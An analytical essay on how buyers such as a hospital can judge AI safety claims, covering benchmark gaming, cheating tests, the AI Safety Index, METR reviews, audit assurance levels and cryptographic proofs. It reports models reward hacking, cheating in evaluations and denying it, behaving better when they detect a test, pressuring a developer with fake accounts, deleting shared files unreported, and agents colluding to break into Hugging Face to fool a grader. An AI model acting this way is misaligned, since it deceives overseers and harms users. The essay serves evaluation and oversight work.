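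Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. Their conflict of interest gives readers a reason to check the counts of private versions, but it matters less for the experiment with identical copies, because simple statistics predict the same effect.

### Building for the test

Developers can also raise a score by training for the test. Singh and colleagues trained models on a fixed budget, varied how much of the training data came from Chatbot Arena, and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions whose results closely track the Arena's rankings. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but gave little benefit on other tasks. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, so they had far more of it to train on than a small laboratory did.

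O'Neill noticed the same thing in schools. Sixth-form pupils reported that a lot of teaching time had gone to assessment, and even to rehearsing for it. Some practice is useful in both cases. A pupil who rehearses French conversation, for example, learns French. But a buyer who sees only the final mark can't tell how much of it came from learning the format of the test.

Training can also teach a model to score well in ways its developer didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking or cheating. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results on practice tasks, and NIST warns that a badly designed task can reward an unintended solution.

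The British government's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in tests where models had to attack simulated computer systems and find a hidden string of characters. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported in July that all five models cheated and most did not admit it when asked. The institute counted it as cheating when a model went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that were not targets.

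*最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8%. If all of GPT-5.4's attempts had succeeded unnoticed, they could have added 14 percentage points to its success rate. The institute manually checks the results it publishes to prevent this.

### Being right once and being right every time

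Many benchmarks give a model one try at each question. But a model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time will be right five times in a row only 86% of the time (0.97⁵). A patient who takes five medicines needs the scribe to get all five doses right, so the hospital should care more about how often that happens than about the scribe's accuracy on a single dose.

Both figures also depend on how the testers chose the questions. As the University of Sydney (2026) explains, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, excluded any question that a leading model could answer at the time, so the first scores were bound to be low. Those scores partly reflected this selection, though people quoted them as evidence of how little AI could do.

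Checking whether a model's answers are consistent can reveal failures that an ordinary score can miss. In *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025), researchers asked models whether a statement about a picture was true, and then whether its negation was true. A model that understands the picture has to give opposite answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer to both up to 87% of the time, although its overall scores were close to the best. One version of the Qwen model always gave the same answer, whatever the picture showed. The newer GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro contradicted themselves less than 10% of the time, so their good scores were probably genuine.

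### Models that suspect a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory tests because their software recognised the test and reduced emissions while it lasted. An AI model may also behave differently in a test, even if no engineer designed it to. OpenAI has said its newer models can often recognise a test, according to a short news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

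Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it detects signs of a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it detects them in 90% of test runs, the testers will measure a rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. In real use, the model may rarely detect such signs, so the rate could be close to 10%. If it detects them just as often in real use, 1.9% is about right, but the testers can't learn that from the test.

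They could look only at the runs in which the model showed no suspicion. A test of 1,000 runs would include 100 of these, with perhaps ten failures, which is too few for a precise estimate. Those 100 runs may also be unusual in other ways.

During an evaluation by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Either would lower the rate of misbehaviour.

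AIAIAI.FYI reports that, as well as using set tests, OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use and sends other AI agents to look for misbehaviour. Monitoring ordinary work probably gives more convincing evidence than set tests, since the model has less reason to think the situation is staged. But this monitoring may be getting harder. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from tests of models before their release, that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

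### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks, including resistance to requests for help with chemical weapons, and reports each separately. The benchmark that attracted news coverage ranks 20 models by how often they cheat when working as agents.

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The scores below come from Gray Swan and from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian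 news report.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

This indicator has a real unit, a run in which the agent cheated. Gray Swan averages the 25 scenarios, so each one counts for 4% of the score however much harm the cheating would do. A model that always cheated in two scenarios and never in the other 23 would score 8.0%, and so would a model that cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario. A buyer could avoid the first model's cheating by not using the model for those two kinds of task, but would have to monitor the second model on every kind of task.

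Most buyers care about the score because they take it as a sign of how the model will behave on more important tasks. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes this inference in its headline. Research that Anthropic published in August, cited by InternetUA, offers some support, since models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But a model could also cheat on dull chores and behave well elsewhere, so testing how it tidies a shared disk can't establish how it behaves in a hospital.

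Suppose a software firm offers the medical director an agent that files notes and updates patients' records without supervision. If the agent runs on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the director has good reason to ask what stops it from taking shortcuts, or to consider another product. The director shouldn't draw conclusions about Google as a whole, because its models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The gap between 0.8% and 1.1% doesn't matter much either, since it would amount to three runs in a thousand. None of these figures measures how accurately a scribe transcribes spoken doses.

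Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. This is sensible, but buyers then have to take the quality of the scenarios on trust.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Up to 3 June 2026, it collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a questionnaire, which five of the companies answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven experts then graded each company in each domain, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

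Anthropic scored highest with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

In one respect the Index is better than the school tables O'Neill criticised, which only compared schools with each other. The experts graded companies against absolute standards, so a reader can see that even the top company did not impress them much. They also explained their grades and recommended improvements, such as Anthropic restoring its earlier commitments to pause development. These comments are closer than the grades to the informed judgement O'Neill wants.

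The overall score has no real unit. Nothing shows that a B for sharing information is worth the same as a B for existential safety, which concerns plans for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe for humanity. The order can also mean little. In the middle of the table, Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud, by 0.88 to 0.87, even though Z.ai got an F for governance, Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and their letters matched in the other five domains. This is presumably because the letters hide small differences in the marks. The institute also keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so a C might mean that all seven experts agreed or that some gave an A and others an F.

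The Index gives disclosure a lot of weight, but unlike the Foundation Model Transparency Index, it also measures other things. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, including whether the company took part in the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A careful company that published little would do badly. O'Neill might think this partly fair, since outsiders can't place trust well without evidence, but a company can also improve its grade by publishing more about its practices without changing them.

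The medical director could use the Index to see which companies have given experts some reason to think they take safety seriously. It contains almost no information about a scribe. User privacy, which the hospital cares about, is one of nine indicators under "current harms", along with military use of AI. The director would learn more from the evidence the institute collected on privacy than from the overall grade.

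The two rankings also put companies in different orders. OpenAI's best model cheats less than Anthropic's, but Anthropic has the higher grade. Google DeepMind came third of nine companies, although one of its models came last of 20 for cheating. These results are consistent because the rankings measure different things. A buyer can't use either one to determine which company is "safest".

### The case for using indicators anyway

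A medical director with two weeks to decide would still be worse off without indicators. A shared test lets the director compare 20 models in a few minutes and costs the hospital nothing. Otherwise, the director would have to read several long system cards that may not be comparable, or pay an expert.

Rankings also identify the weakest performers. Gray Swan's gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too wide to attribute to chance, and Google's customers can now ask about it. League tables seem to have helped the weakest Welsh schools most, and a company near the bottom of a public ranking may improve too. It may also train its model to pass that particular test, so the test has to change over time.

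Leaked questions, selective reporting and test awareness nearly always make a model look better than it is, so a bad score is usually more informative than a good one. This suggests using public rankings to rule out weak models, then choosing among the rest on evidence of how well they do the actual job. The developer should have a chance to explain a bad score before its model is ruled out, because testers also make mistakes. In the AI Security Institute's study of cheating, one task was impossible because the testers had set it up wrongly.

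### What better evidence costs

Held-out tests, which testers keep secret from developers, are a good defence against memorised answers but are less useful against cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave AI agents programming problems in a setting where it was easy to cheat, for example by writing a program that looked up the expected answers. They secretly held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, but this barely helped them detect cheating, perhaps because an honest but faulty program also fails the hidden cases. An AI judge detected unambiguous cheating very well.

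Keeping test questions secret also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't inspect the questions, and testers have to keep writing new ones. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can also record the questions.

Testers can instead plant a shortcut in a task and see whether the model takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with tasks that an agent performs by typing commands into a computer. Because the tester knows where the shortcut is, a program can detect its use without relying on anyone's opinion. But the method only catches cheating that uses the planted shortcut, and someone has to build one into every task.

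Using several measures makes it harder to improve the score without improving the work. A hospital might count wrong doses and missing symptoms, and also time how long doctors spend correcting each note. A scribe that avoided wrong doses by leaving doses out would do badly on correction time. Each measure takes staff time, and managers will be tempted to add them up into one number, which brings back the problem of the missing unit.

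To stop selective reporting, Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every score permanently and to limit how many private versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Developers would then have to reveal the scores of versions they never released. Some would probably compare versions in-house instead, where outsiders can't count them. But a buyer can still ask a supplier how many versions it tested and whether it measured the published score after choosing one.

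Experts need a lot of time to read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did. The AI Security Institute ran each of three OpenAI models 475 times. At 20 minutes per transcript, one person would need about 12 working weeks to read all 1,425. The institute therefore used an AI monitor to search for cheating, and tested it against examples people had found by hand. NIST used a similar tool and had people confirm every case of successful cheating it flagged. Both warn that the tools may miss cases, so their counts are probably too low. Reading a random sample of the transcripts the tool did not flag would give some idea of how many cases it misses.

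Evidence from real use avoids many of these problems, but it is messy. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents from sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code. Nobody has verified the reports. An AI model sorted them and rated 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and about four in five as minor or negligible. Nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, so the collection can't show how often they misbehave. A popular model will also attract more complaints than an obscure one, even if it is better.

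METR, a research group that tests AI models, compiled a smaller but more detailed collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, that is useful for other questions. In 25 of its cases, the agent overstepped its instructions and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But none of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of these incidents. A hospital can act on that finding by keeping logs and reviewing them.

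The hospital can also count all the notes the scribe writes, a total that public collections lack. If the scribe writes 8,000 notes in a month and doctors correct a dose in 16 of them, doctors found a dose error in 1 note in 500. The hospital still has to check a sample of signed notes against recordings, with patients' consent, to find errors that doctors missed. It should not reward departments for a low rate of corrections, because the easiest way to lower the rate is to stop reporting corrections.

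## Getting an independent and informed judgement

The hospital can count the errors in its own notes, but it can't examine the company that built the model. For that it needs the kind of judge O'Neill describes, with the time and experience to assess the evidence and no stake in the answer. Anyone who arranges such an examination has to decide who judges, what they may see, who pays them and who controls what they publish. A bad choice on any one of these can undermine the whole examination. If the experts see only the public product, they can say little about the company behind it. Even with full access, they can't help the hospital if the company can suppress their report.

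### Who judges and what they may see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, discuss all four questions, though they don't settle who should pay. They want outside auditors with access to confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to evaluate the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. They define a "frontier" system as a general-purpose one no more than a year behind the best. They think publishing more would not be enough, because developers have good reasons to keep some details secret and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret.

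Such experts are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, METR has between 21 and 50, and Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, has 15 to 20. Many other people who know enough to do the work own shares in the developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other shareholders help if they disclose what they own. They would also train university researchers as auditors.

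Competitors also know enough to make an informed judgement, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed each other's systems. A competitor has no wish to flatter a rival, but it has a commercial interest in the result and may go easy on a company that will assess it next. Governments don't have those conflicts of interest, but they struggle to match the industry's salaries and keep up with its pace. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour private auditors under public oversight, partly so that no single institution controls all the scrutiny of AI.

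The auditors' level of access matters at least as much. With "black-box" access, they can send a system inputs and read its outputs, as a customer can. "Gray-box" access adds a partial view of the system's workings, such as the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model produces before its answer. With "white-box" access, auditors can also inspect the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Even white-box access doesn't show how the company makes decisions, so auditors also need documents and interviews with staff.

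### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Example of a conclusion | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with reasoning text and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between the documents and actual practice |
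| 2, moderate | Months | Gray-box access, decision records, samples of logs, interviews across the company | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
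| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to take the company's word. At level 1 the auditor largely accepts what staff say. At level 2 the auditor relies mostly on evidence it gathered directly, which is enough to catch sloppiness or a flattering selection of test results. Only levels 3 and 4 are meant to catch a company that is lying. Brundage and colleagues think governments that distrust each other might need level 4 to verify an agreement on AI safety.

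An audit's level describes how thoroughly the auditor looked. An auditor could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are dreadful, so the medical director can't tell from a brochure advertising a "level 2 audit" what the auditor found.

Audits at the lower levels are also prone to what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, where the auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company. An auditor might correctly report that M 4.1 refuses to help with chemical weapons while the company's own engineers use a stronger model without those safeguards. Or the auditor might test M 4.1 in March, before the company connects it to a new tool in April that changes what it can do. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and want the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

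They estimate, very loosely, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. No hospital would pay that to choose a scribe. But if 1,000 hospitals relied on the same $1 million audit of the underlying model, the cost would work out to $1,000 each. The hospitals would still have to test the scribe on their own wards, because the proposal covers companies that develop frontier models, not those that only deploy them.

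### METR's two reviews

Two METR reviews from 2026 show what companies have agreed to in practice. The Frontier Risk Report, published in May, examined whether AI agents working inside four leading companies might intentionally cause harm there. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour, which led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

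| | Frontier Risk Report (May) | Investigation of OpenAI's agents (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | METR | Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group |
| What they saw | The most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and information on how the companies use and monitor them | About 1,300 full transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, during six days on OpenAI's premises |
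| Who paid | METR takes no fee for such work, but accepts free access and computing credits | No fee, but about $400,000 in free credits |
| Who controlled publication | METR, except that each company decided which of its non-public evidence could appear | METR, except that OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms |

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that a METR researcher also spent several weeks working inside Anthropic for the May report. METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected the danger to grow within months. It says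 its broad access let it state these limits without the caveats its earlier work had needed.

*METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's copy of METR's announcement, states that the companies had no editorial control. But *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article that calls for compulsory reviews, points out that the companies could redact the appendices about themselves and could withdraw without any public record that they had taken part.

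The right to leave quietly is the more serious weakness. Suppose six companies join a review, two see alarming private results and withdraw, and the other four appear in an accurate and fairly reassuring report. Readers wouldn't know that the worst third of the evidence was missing. Nothing suggests that this happened in May, but outsiders couldn't have told if it had. METR could fix this weakness by publishing the list of participants before anyone has results.

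In August, OpenAI had more say over the investigation. The agreement limited it to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, and OpenAI chose the dates. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, lists questions the investigation didn't cover, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went and whether the company's planned remedies would help. OpenAI wrote its own report, which the investigators neither saw in advance nor checked.

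Within those limits, they found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* recounts that when the incident became public, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because securing the solutions won't stop an agent that is trying to fool the grader.

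OpenAI also deserves some credit. It had planned for two days on site, but when the investigators complained of gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and gave them more data. Even so, three people working for six days would have had less than seven minutes per transcript if they had done nothing else on site. The transcripts were extremely long, and the investigators had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the attack. They could not run the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had shut it down.

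OpenAI could comment on drafts as well as redact them, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR discloses that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Few auditors would admit this, and the admission helps readers decide how far to trust the report, but they can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. METR also states at the start that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is useful because it lets readers rely on someone who has seen the missing passages.

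METR had asked for more than this in July. According to The Decoder, it wanted independent researchers to lead investigations of serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. The researchers would be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for the causes of the behaviour. METR accepted that this work could take months.

In January, Brundage and colleagues called level 1 the peak of current practice. They thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year, and level 3 possibly in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. The claim about level 1 is now out of date. METR's May review went beyond level 1 because it covered whole companies, used confidential information about how they operate and included a researcher placed inside one of them. It still relied on the companies' own statements on some points, such as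 how they had trained their models' reasoning, so it was probably somewhere between levels 1 and 2. METR lists a second, similar review, which ran from August to October.

The claim that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible still looks right in December. Auditors at level 3 would stay for years, examine whatever they chose and be paid by someone other than the company. The August investigators read an unusual amount of raw reasoning, but they had six days and a list of seven questions.

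### Meeting the standard and still failing

Even a well-paid auditor with full access can produce a worthless report if the standard requires too little. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case in American forensic laboratories, which use probabilistic genotyping software to estimate whose DNA is in a crime-scene sample. The makers of one leading program, STRmix, say laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases.

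The software calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(DNA evidence if the suspect contributed) ÷ P(DNA evidence if the suspect did not).

If the probability of the evidence is 0.5 when the suspect's DNA is in the sample and 0.0005 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 1,000. This ratio multiplies the odds based on the other evidence. If those odds are 1 to 10,000 that the suspect's DNA is in the sample, they rise to 1 to 10, not to 1,000 to 1. The ratio depends on human decisions, especially the analyst's estimate of how many people's DNA is in the sample.

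The software is less reliable for some samples, such as those with very little DNA. A laboratory therefore has to test it before using it on real cases, to establish the range of samples for which it works acceptably. Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits. Judges in two federal cases excluded results because the samples fell outside the established range. In another case, the court treated compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit the evidence.

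One such standard is ASB 018, published in 2020 by a standards board that the American Academy of Forensic Sciences set up. Jin and colleagues compared it with audit reports from five laboratories. All five reports could be read as compliant, yet they fell short of what the standard was meant to achieve. The standard's developers wanted laboratories to test the whole process, including the people, but the audits mostly measured the software alone. The developers also wanted laboratories to restrict use of the software where it had failed, but the audits avoided calling errors failures and set no such restrictions. The reports also left out details that an outsider would need to check them.

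Jin and colleagues blame the wording. ASB 018 leaves important terms undefined and requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" things. Under this wording, a laboratory could test mixtures of two, three and four people's DNA, find frequent errors with four, write a paragraph considering them and carry on as before. It would not be allowed to do so if the standard required it to stop using the software on any type of sample for which the error rate exceeded a stated limit.

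This is "audit-washing", where an audit lends credibility to a system that doesn't deserve it. Researchers have described the same risk under New York City's law on audits of hiring software. An AI developer could easily do this under a standard that told auditors to "consider" how well an AI scribe handles different accents. An auditor who tested three accents and recorded the errors would have complied, and the hospital would see only the certificate.

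The study examined only five reports and did not show that any DNA result was wrong. The laboratories were also auditing software they wanted to use, so some of the fault may lie with their lack of independence rather than the standard's wording.

This causes some difficulty for O'Neill, who dislikes detailed, standardised requirements and wants to leave room for judgement. ASB 018 left plenty of room, and the laboratories used it to hold themselves to weaker requirements. Her position can survive if the judge, rather than the institution being judged, has that freedom. Brundage and colleagues roughly agree. They would let auditors choose their own methods and widen an inquiry when they find something odd, but would have them fix the criteria for success before seeing the results. Jin and colleagues would add a minimum that every audit must include, and would have people from outside the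 laboratories help write the standard.

### Who pays the auditor

In most industries, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, which Brundage and colleagues call the "auditee pays" model. This gives even an honest auditor a reason to keep the client happy. Suppose a developer pays $500,000 a year and the auditor hopes to keep the contract for ten years. If a harsh report carries a 30% chance of losing the client, it costs the auditor an expected $1.5 million in fees. Making each payment independent of the result wouldn't help, because the auditor would still worry about losing future contracts.

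Auditor capture happens when such pressures lead an auditor to serve the client instead of the people who rely on the audit. The standard example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from it for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was partly checking work it had helped to design, and it rewarded its own staff for satisfying clients. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 limited the consulting that auditors could do for companies they audited, but auditors still depended on their clients' fees.

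Audit firms in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. Frontier AI has too few companies for this rule to work well. An auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to keep each below 15% of its fees, and ten to keep each to 10%. It could take on other kinds of work, but then it would have less time to become expert in frontier models.

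Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and an industry-wide levy. Insurers look promising because they lose money if an audit understates a risk, but this only applies to harms they may have to pay for. A patient who never discovers that a wrong dose came from the scribe will never make a claim. A levy would weaken the link between a company's payment and its own auditor, if the company didn't also choose the auditor. There is little evidence on how well any of these options work, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of them yet, though they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. The paper's 48 contributors include three people from METR and two from Apollo Research, who know the work well but whose organisations would benefit from more of it.

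METR takes no fees, so it avoids the usual conflict of interest. But it can't study an internal model without the company's permission, and it used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits in August. Its worry about being invited back is much like an auditor's worry about future contracts. Having someone else pay wouldn't fix this. An evaluator would need a right of access that it couldn't lose by writing a harsh report, and a company can't convincingly offer that while it remains free to refuse access next time.

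Some smaller safeguards can be adopted without first changing how evaluations are paid for. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has published a standard called AEF-1 that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Brundage and colleagues also propose a mandatory waiting period for people moving between auditors and developers, and standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for the most favourable terms.

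### What zero-knowledge proofs can settle

Auditors and developers both have secrets to protect. A developer doesn't want to hand over its model's weights, which could be worth billions of dollars, and an auditor doesn't want the developer to see the test questions and train on them. One partial solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing why.

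Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend suspects they are identical. The friend holds one in each hand, puts both behind their back, and either swaps them or doesn't. The friend then shows you the balls again, and you say whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you would have to guess, and you would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After you answer correctly 20 times, your friend is convinced that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which one is red.

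For an AI model, the procedure could go like this:

1. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. This works like a fingerprint. It reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the developer can't change them later without detection.
2. The auditor supplies test questions.
3. The developer runs the model on them and publishes the score, with a proof that a model matching the fingerprint produced it.
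4. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

If the cryptography is sound, this settles whether the developer ran the test on the model it had committed to and reported the score correctly. With further proofs, a hospital could confirm that its scribe runs on the version the auditor tested, not a cheaper substitute. These checks are useful because a developer can replace a model at any time and the hospital would find it hard to notice.

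But a proof covers only the computation. If the test measures words when it should measure doses, the developer can still prove that the scribe got a good score on a bad test. If an AI judge marked the answers, the proof shows that the judge gave those marks, but not whether they were right. The developer can also read the auditor's questions under this procedure, so the auditor would have to use them only once or protect them some other way. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried evaluations on protected hardware designed to keep both sides' information secret, but so far only with small systems that were not in real use.

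A proof about one model also cannot show whether another exists. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and give the example of someone carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Every proof about the official copy would still hold. Auditors would need records of all the company's computing to have much chance of noticing secret models, and they would still have to talk to staff. Producing the proofs also takes far more computing than running the model. Brundage and colleagues include cryptographic records of training and deployment among the tools for levels 3 and 4.

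Cryptography can replace trust on a narrow question of fact, but the medical director, who can't read the proof, will still have to trust someone who can.

### Who checks the checkers

If the hospital can't simply trust the developer, it also needs a reason to trust the auditor. Someone could audit the auditor, but then someone would have to check that person too, without end. O'Neill accepts that the chain has to end in trust, which is why she calls trust-free accountability a mirage. Accountability can still help people place their trust where they have better reasons for it. The medical director knows no more about METR's competence than about OpenAI's, but METR has less to gain from a favourable report, and it publishes the terms on which it worked.

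This is a good reply to someone who demands certainty, but it leaves open how many checkers to have. Suppose a company hides the evidence of 10% of its faults from every auditor, and each auditor independently misses 20% of the rest. One auditor will then miss 28% of all the faults (10% + 0.2 × 90%). Two auditors will both miss 13.6%, and three will all miss 10.7%. However many the company hires, the figure will never fall below 10%. A second auditor is well worth having, but after that it is better to spend the money on getting at the hidden evidence, for example by protecting employees who report it.

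The same reasoning applies to a body that oversees auditors. Brundage and colleagues want one modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit that sets standards for auditors and accredits them. It could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access, and fine auditors who did bad work or revoke their accreditation. Many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments would share the power to appoint and remove them, to make the body harder to capture.

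The American board's record gives some reason for caution. Its inspectors have repeatedly complained that auditors pay too little attention to detail and that they tick boxes instead of looking for deeper problems. Investors are better off knowing this, but two decades of inspection have not fixed the problem.

Such a body would take years to set up. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues suggest that philanthropists, insurers and others pay for regular public assessments of the auditors. These would include checking whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. O'Neill's proposal needs this kind of test because she doesn't explain what to do when competent judges disagree. Two auditors might read the same 200 transcripts and judge whether the agent had broken its instructions in each. If they agreed on 190, outsiders would have some reason to rely on either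 auditor. If they agreed on 110, their experience and independence would count for much less. But someone would first have to get the developer to release the transcripts to both.

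## Reporting to people who are not experts

An auditor with full access and no conflict of interest can still write a report that the medical director doesn't understand. O'Neill thinks institutions often neglect this problem because they confuse transparency with communication. In her part of the briefing by O'Neill and Bardrick, she writes that transparency is "only a matter of putting content in the public domain". A company that puts a document on its website has been transparent, but it hasn't communicated unless the people it meant to inform can follow and judge it.

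### What publishing leaves undone

People can't use much of what institutions publish. In the Reith Lectures, O'Neill warned that "a flood of unsorted information and misinformation" only confuses people unless someone sorts it. A hospital that collected system cards from 40 developers would probably be no closer to knowing which AI scribe to buy.

Publicity can also make the information worse. O'Neill suggests that people who know their words will become public may massage the truth, as when head teachers write bland references. Suppose an engineer finds that a model misbehaves in long conversations. In a private memo, the engineer might write, "We don't understand this and I wouldn't release it." If the company publishes its memos, the engineer might instead write that "extended interactions warrant further study", which gives managers a weaker warning than they need.

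Openness also does little to prevent lying. Close relatives often trust each other without disclosing their finances or love lives, and a fraudster can publish a great deal. A developer could put every test result online and still lie about whether it had trained the model on the test questions.

O'Neill overstates this last point when she says that transparency does nothing to reduce deception unless someone has already deceived. People who expect to have to disclose their records may decide not to deceive. By 2017 she accepted that transparency gives institutions some incentive to meet the standards expected of them.

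O'Neill would prefer people to have specific information that they can trace to a source and check, ideally by asking questions. She recalls that Socrates published nothing because he worried that written words would reach people who couldn't discuss them with him. The medical director can't question a system card either, but the developer could name someone who will take questions by phone.

### What informed consent is for

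The consent forms that O'Neill mocked in her audit lecture are transparent without communicating much. In the Reith Lectures, she argues that consent matters because it shows that nobody deceived or coerced the person. People therefore need information whose accuracy they can check, which she admits is demanding. She finds the common claim that informed consent protects autonomy obscure, since consent matters just as much when people choose timidly or thoughtlessly. Consent also can't replace trust, because a patient who relies on a surgeon's explanation already trusts the surgeon.

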